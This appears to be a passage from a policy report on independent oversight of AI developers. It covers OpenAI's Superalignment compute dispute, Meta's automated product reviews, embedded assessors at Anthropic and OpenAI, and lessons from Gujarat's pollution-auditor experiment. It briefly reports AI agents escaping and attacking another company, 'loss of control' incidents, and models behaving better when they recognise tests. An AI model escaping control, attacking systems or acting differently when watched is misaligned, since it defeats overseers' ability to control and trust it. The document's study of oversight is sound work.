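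OpenAI also halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days after the September escape. The accidents and the public reaction seem to explain these changes better than any reviewer's advice. OpenAI announced a pause in some training before METR published its findings on the July attack. METR's investigation mattered more for outsiders, who would otherwise have had to rely on OpenAI's account of its own failure.

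### Superalignment and its computing power

OpenAI had earlier run into trouble with a safety team that had its own leaders but depended on the company for computing power, its main resource. In July 2023 it set up the Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and Jan Leike led the team. OpenAI promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, over four years.

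Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products. Fortune reported the same month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never come close to getting 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the team's work more deeply into the rest of the company's research.

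The promise was vague enough that OpenAI could have given the team very little computing power without clearly breaking it. A company that promises a team a fifth of its computers over four years can say in the first year that most of that share is still to come. By the fourth year it will own many more computers, and a fifth of the number it started with will be a small part of the total.

Superalignment did research and did not approve releases, so the dispute provides little evidence about whether OpenAI ignored particular warnings. But like NASA's safety office at Johnson, the team had its own managers yet could do only the work that others would fund.

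OpenAI later devoted a large share of its computing power to monitoring, but only after its agents had broken into another company, when the benefit was much easier to see.

### Meta automates its product reviews

Meta's change concerned everyday products more than its most advanced AI models. For years human reviewers had assessed whether updates to Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp might violate users' privacy, harm children or spread dangerous content. In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, and software would usually give the team an immediate decision with a list of requirements.

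Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated ones. NPR's documents indicated that Meta was also considering automating decisions on sensitive subjects, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation and told staff that automated checks had replaced much of the manual work. It described the cuts as a sign that its risk programme had matured.

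Software has one advantage over human reviewers because it has no career interests. It may also apply rules more consistently than a person tired from reading dozens of questionnaires. If it handled routine cases well, the remaining reviewers could spend longer on difficult ones, though Meta's job cuts left fewer people to do so.

The larger problem is that the proponents fill in the questionnaire. Suppose a team adds a feature that suggests new contacts to teenagers and describes it as a small change to the search page. The software may approve it, which would be correct if the description were accurate. An experienced reviewer might have asked who would appear in the suggestions. After working on the feature for months, the team may sincerely think it is routine.

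Neither NPR's report nor Meta's replies give figures for how many harmful updates got through before and after the change, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the review steps Meta removed were useful.

### The case for keeping reviewers inside the project

Anthropic's experience also supports the view that safety staff should work inside the projects they check. Bowman's group had spent more than two years on arguments about the safety of AI models, including hypothetical future ones. He found that working with a real model changed the group's priorities considerably. For instance, the group learned that the case against two or three of its nine paths to catastrophe depended on a problem with file permissions that nobody had been tracking. An outsider who read only the company's policies would probably not have noticed the problem.

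Bowman also found external review difficult to arrange. Anthropic and METR needed several attempts to work out which files METR should see, what it should ask for and how employees should answer. During the review, METR considered testing Anthropic's monitors with its own examples of bad behaviour, but dropped the idea after Anthropic's researchers explained that the monitors were meant to detect different things.

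That was probably sensible, but it meant METR relied on the people it was reviewing to decide whether a test was worth running. A reviewer who knows less than the proponents will often have to either trust their judgment or risk spending weeks on a test that proves nothing.

Speed is another reason for integration. A committee that meets every two weeks could not have caught the September escape within 15 minutes. Effective monitoring has to run inside the training system, and its designers need to know in detail how researchers use that system.

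Insiders had ample opportunity to correct Anthropic's mistake about training pressure but did not. People close to the work seem better at finding technical faults, while outsiders may be better at questioning beliefs that insiders share. A developer can use both, as Anthropic did. It can also separate the power to stop a project from daily monitoring. OpenAI's new off switch is part of the same computer system as the research, but research teams don't have to build it or remember to include it.

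### Why these cases cannot measure the effect of separation

The public sees a badly skewed sample of what reviewers do. If a reviewer persuades a team to abandon a dangerous test in its first week, there is no accident or cancelled launch to report, and usually no announcement. The company also has little reason to disclose that a manager overruled a reviewer's objection if the test happened to go well.

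Two hypothetical developers each plan ten dangerous tests in a year. At the first, reviewers stop eight, and one of the remaining two goes wrong and reaches the newspapers. At the second, reviewers stop none, but by luck only one test does any harm, and it also reaches the newspapers. Outsiders see one accident at each company, even though the first company's reviewers were far more effective.

Companies also choose many of the successes they publish. Anthropic deserves credit for releasing METR's criticisms, but both reviewers considered the model low-risk, so readers cannot infer how Anthropic would have treated a review if the reviewer had called the model dangerous.

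Failures are also disclosed unevenly. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack before OpenAI knew that it was responsible. In a November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general alleged that the attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. This is only an allegation, and some of the 80 may have been minor. But if the number is roughly right, the well-known incidents are a small and probably unrepresentative part of the total.

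Better review can make a company look worse. OpenAI found the September escape quickly because it had expanded its monitoring after July. A company without such monitoring might have had the same escape, missed it and reported no incidents that month.

There is also no proper comparison group. Between July and November 2026, OpenAI changed its safety leadership, monitoring, network isolation and training rules, while its models became more capable. If it has fewer serious incidents next year, nobody will be able to say which change was responsible. Comparing companies is also difficult, because a developer that invites outside reviewers may already have been more careful.

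METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to a comparison. METR examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks, which may help show how the companies differ. But all four had agreed to take part and had the same outside reviewer, so the report cannot show what happens to a company without one.

A developer could learn more about the effect of separate review from its own routine tests. It could randomly assign half of them to a separate team for review, leave the other half to the people running them, and then have someone else look for faults in all of them. Most of these tests would be harmless, so skipping the extra check for half would put few people at risk. The results might not apply to a decision about a model worth billions of dollars, where executives have far more reason to resist a reviewer's advice.

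## Can outside assessors supply the independence that internal review lacks?

Outside assessors can supply some of the independence that internal review lacks, but working for a different employer isn't enough if the company under review chooses them, pays them or decides what they may see. The best evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution auditors in India, where new rules made the auditors much more honest. In autumn 2026, AI developers began inviting outsiders to work in their offices, but the developers kept control over what the outsiders see and some control over what they publish.

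### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996, highly polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire an outside firm each year to audit their pollution. The auditors visit three times a year for about a day, measure what comes out of the chimneys and drains, and report to the factory and the state regulator. The formal rules were strict. Auditors needed technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. A factory that submitted no audit could lose its water and electricity.

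But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Suppose the legal limit for a pollutant is 100 and the auditor measures 130. If he reports 130, the factory may face a penalty and will probably hire someone else next year. If he writes 95, he keeps the client and gains a reputation that attracts other factories. He can also save money by writing 95 without measuring anything.

Some auditors seem to have done that. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Regulators, auditors and factories all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable.

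The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on all 473 eligible factories in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly chose 233 factories to follow new rules for two years and left the other 240 under the old ones. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to use that auditor.
- A central pool of money, which the researchers had raised, paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per factory.
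- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the standard, and many of the false readings were just below the limit. The new rules cut the rate by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more truthfully for the factories under the new rules, so the improvement didn't come just from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones.

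The factories under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations when the researchers took their own measurements about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest factories made most of the reduction. Accurate readings put them at the greatest risk, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limit.

The trial can't show which change produced the results, because every factory under the new rules got all of the changes. Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to think that the changes depended on each other. An auditor with better pay but no repeat measurements could take a bribe as well as the fee. With repeat measurements alone, he would still want a reputation for leniency, since factories would still choose whom to hire. Random assignment would help little if the fee didn't cover the laboratory tests. Their non-experimental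 evidence suggests that paying for accuracy had some additional effect in the second year. A government that copied only the central pool could not count on the same results.

### What carries over to AI

Honest reporting depended on the terms the auditors worked under as well as their character. Even if an AI developer chooses an assessor that deserves its excellent reputation, the terms can still bias the assessor's reports in the developer's favour.

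Measurements of AI models would be much harder to repeat. A second team can put the same kind of instrument into the same chimney, but nobody has an instrument that measures how likely an AI model is to deceive its developer. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that test results may not tell us much outside the settings of the test. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, like a factory that turns on its filters on the day of the audit. The colleges in Gujarat avoided this problem by arriving unannounced, but it is difficult to disguise a test from a model that has learned to recognise tests. A second team could still check simpler things, such as whether the first team missed serious incidents in the same set of records.

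Money also matters less to some AI assessors than it did to Gujarat's auditors. METR, the research group that investigated the July attack on Hugging Face, doesn't take payment from AI companies. But it has disclosed that it has a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers, because they let it work with unreleased models and use their products without paying for all the computing. A central pool would not remove this dependence. Only a few companies build the most advanced models, so an assessor that offends one has few others to work with, whereas a Gujarat auditor who offended one factory still had hundreds.

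Finally, Gujarat's factories cut their pollution because the regulator could punish them. But if an outside assessor reports that an AI model is dangerous, the developer may have no legal duty to act.

### Why assessors wanted to work inside the companies

Outside testers have usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine Astra but got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

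Government testers face the same difficulty, even though taxpayers pay them. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that the UK's AI Security Institute could not verify whether the final version of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked. OpenAI said that its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed that they did. The institute still depended on OpenAI for enough time and access to test the final version itself.

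Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, and a tester who can only send questions to a model can't find out, for example, whether anyone reads the monitoring alerts.

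Investigating after an accident is also difficult. METR and Redwood Research had planned to spend two days at OpenAI studying the July attack. According to Reuters, they spent six days there over three visits, and received a more complete set of the agents' records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

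An embedded assessor is an outsider with continuing access inside a developer. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to having embedded assessors. On 12 September OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to do the same and to give them "employee-like access". Such assessors could combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's independence, but only if the developer does not control them in other ways.

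### Anthropic and Accenture

In mid-September Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded assessor, with Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leading the work. Anthropic said embedded assessors would have access comparable to an employee's and could observe training, speak to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and uses its models.

Anthropic pays for this work directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. NPR said the partnership was meant to get more businesses to use Anthropic's tools, and noted that the companies' press releases about the assessments didn't address the possible conflict of interest.

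The other business could matter more than the assessment fee. If, to use invented figures, Faculty earned $10 million from the assessment and Accenture earned $200 million from the joint business, a harsh report that angered Anthropic could put $210 million at risk. Paying Faculty from a central pool would protect only the $10 million. For this reason, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded assessors should have no other significant business with the developers they assess.

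Accenture's size may help it stay independent. It has many other clients, so losing Anthropic would probably not ruin it, whereas a small nonprofit might struggle if a major developer shut it out. Anthropic was also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own money. That would avoid the problem of Anthropic paying its assessors, but Anthropic would still choose them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

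OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November 2026.

| Assessor | What it examines | A notable limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, speaking to staff whom OpenAI selects |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than the study METR had proposed |
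| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, with no published results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

The four have access that outsiders rarely get. According to ITPro, OpenAI offered source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needed. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it is studying. Transluce's staff will read models' raw reasoning and many records from past training and tests, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

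Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

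This last rule could keep an assessor from hearing what it most needs to know. Suppose an engineer thinks a colleague removed a worrying result from a safety report. If her name isn't on the approved list, she can't discuss it privately with Apollo. She could still use OpenAI's internal channels, but an outside assessor is most useful to someone who doesn't trust those channels.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments existed yet, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and ask OpenAI to confirm things they had learned informally. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, adds that Apollo can suggest which employees to approve. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty,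 but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it looks bad.

OpenAI's choice of subjects may matter as much as the limits on access. As thezvi pointed out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An internal auditor could do that, but would not be an outsider. He also thought Goodfire's role looked like contract work. However, he noted a report that Goodfire had turned down a possible purchase by OpenAI for more than $5 billion, which suggests it is not simply trying to please the company.

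Early signs from Apollo Research are mixed. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pilot with OpenAI and stressed Apollo's right to explain publicly what it could not examine. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quoted Apollo's head of research in December as saying that OpenAI treated the pilot as covering "one part of one model's training".

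Transluce's terms fix one weakness of OpenAI's internal review. Transluce can take a disagreement directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, whereas OpenAI's framework gives an overruled member of its own advisory group no such route. The committee will also receive Transluce's full, unredacted findings. Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and whether OpenAI agreed. OpenAI can still refuse with little consequence if readers don't care, but they will at least know that it refused.

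### Who controls the report?

Amodei said in September that outside assessors should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI soon agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported in October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought strict control over what assessors could publish. The people said this was still true on 5 October, though one thought Anthropic's position had changed by 8 October.

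Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. If Anthropic treats Faculty, its first embedded assessor, as new, Faculty will need Anthropic's permission to publish.

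OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and assessors can say whether OpenAI made major redactions. Under its agreement, Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

These rights to disclose restrictions are useful, but they can't replace the missing evidence. For example, a report might state that "OpenAI removed material that affected our conclusion about monitoring". Readers would have reason to be suspicious but wouldn't know whether the monitoring failed once or every week. A board committee with the full report could find out, though it might not tell the public.

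An assessor may also soften a report without being told to. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report on the July attack after hearing from OpenAI. They stood by their findings and said the report omitted nothing important to their conclusions, apart from nonpublic information that OpenAI redacted. But they said some of their decisions reflected a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

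Outside assessors can reasonably worry, without any personal greed, that harsh criticism will make the next developer refuse an investigation and that the public may learn less overall as a result. But the more valuable the next invitation is, the stronger their reason to be gentle now. Developers can benefit from this without asking for any changes.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety employees. All three had been closely involved with the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to thezvi, and one, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators. thezvi described the ostensible reason as improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Two of the three have linked their dismissal to their contact with evaluators, and OpenAI disputes this.

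The dismissals don't prove retaliation. A company has to be able to dismiss people who give away its secrets, and outsiders can't judge the case without knowing what the three employees shared. But other employees have to decide what to tell assessors without knowing exactly what they're allowed to share, and some will probably say less to be safe.

The three later criticised OpenAI's programme. Korbak called Altman's promise of employee-like access an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly. Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, wrote that in the week he left he watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate when Altman had already promised that access, and nobody had a good answer. The three have an obvious grievance against their former employer, but Transluce's description of its access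 supports them on this point.

In September, evaluators published their minimum conditions for outside assessment in a letter that more than 200 researchers have signed. The conditions include broad access, independent control of findings, and protection from retaliation. That protection would also need to cover employees who talk to the assessors, who have more to lose than the assessors do.

### Moving beyond voluntary assessors

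On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, but the one-page accord does not specify how the reviews should work. OpenAI has presented its four assessments as supporting this commitment. Since the accord is voluntary and does not define independence, a developer could choose a friendly assessor, give it two weeks for the review and plausibly claim to have complied.

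Illinois went further in July with an audit law, SB 315. About two months later, NPR reported that no law required outside evaluations, perhaps because SB 315's duties did not yet apply. A legal requirement stops developers from simply avoiding audits, but it doesn't guarantee honest ones. In Gujarat, factories faced severe penalties for skipping compulsory audits, and they still bought false reports. Much also depends on who picks and pays the auditors.

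California legislators have pursued a public registry of AI auditors. A registry could help a developer find a qualified auditor and help the public learn about the auditor's other clients, but it would not prevent the developer from choosing the most lenient auditor listed. In Gujarat, audits were lenient even though the state had certified all the auditors.

The same difficulty affects proposals for government-licensed private verifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several such schemes. The FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House introduced in July, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers who report to federal overseers. Connecticut has created a trial in which the state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help companies defend themselves in court. Supporters argue that private verifiers know the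 technology better than an agency does, and that competition will keep their standards up to date.

Competition could also lower verifiers' standards, since a developer that wants a certificate will prefer a verifier likely to grant one. The government could take away a lenient verifier's licence, but only if it detected the leniency. Gujarat's regulator had this power but still gave most audit reports only a cursory review, because it assumed they were unreliable.

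AI Frontiers prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger may have to pay for the damage, even if the developer persuaded it that the model was safe. It therefore has a much better reason to look carefully than a verifier who has already collected a fee. It could also refuse to cover a model until the developer improved the safeguards.

Insurance works less well for the worst disasters. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage, and an insurer has agreed to pay at most $1 billion. The average damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's average payout is only $1 million, so the insurer has little reason to spend more than that to find out whether the risk is real. Insurers also lack long records of AI accidents to use in setting prices, and they may not share what they learn.

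A central pool, as in Gujarat, would address the problem of payment. Each large developer could contribute according to its size, and an independent body could use the money to pay the assessors it assigns. The assessors would also need a legal right of access, or developers could obstruct those they hadn't chosen by telling them very little.

| Arrangement | Who selects | Who pays | Who grants access | Who controls publication |
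|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old audits | Factory | Factory | Required by law | Auditor reports to factory and regulator |
| Gujarat's trial | Researchers, at random | Central pool | Required by law | Auditor reports to factory and regulator |
| Faculty at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | Unsettled in October |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, which also approves the staff | Transluce, with computing from OpenAI | OpenAI | Transluce, after OpenAI's redactions |
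| White House accord | Left open | Left open | Left open | Left open |
| Licensed verifiers | Usually the developer | Usually the developer | Depends on the law | Depends on the law |
| Compulsory insurance | Usually the developer | Developer, through premiums | Developer, as a condition of cover | No automatic publication |

### Trade secrets and the shortage of assessors

Developers' strongest objection to outside assessors concerns trade secrets. An assessor who learns how one company trains its models could pass the method to a competitor, even unintentionally. Some of the same information could help criminals or foreign governments. But a person familiar with the companies' past dealings told Reuters that the secrets can overlap with what an assessor needs to know to judge the risk. For example, a training method might be both commercially valuable and dangerous because it makes a model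 persistent.

The companies have discussed having employees watch the assessors work, and barring assessors from working with two developers at once. An observer might protect secrets, but would also make it harder for other staff to speak freely. The ban could make an assessor more dependent on its developer, since it could work with only one at a time. Secure rooms and delayed publication seem less harmful to independence. Redactions would be easier to trust if someone other than the developer decided which were necessary.

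The shortage of qualified people makes each of these solutions harder. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification laws, told NPR that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. Gujarat's trial began with 42 audit firms that could all do roughly the same work, but AI assessors specialise. Only two or three may be able to examine a particular danger, and choosing among them at random would achieve little if they all depended on the same developers.

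Many of the available experts also know the people they assess. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with enough expertise would probably have crossed paths during their careers. METR works in a shared research centre that hosts some staff of AI companies, and some of the people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. METR has adopted a conflict-of-interest policy under which it weighs the skills it needs against possible bias. A stricter policy would exclude more friends of the developers, but it could leave the team with nobody who understands the training code.
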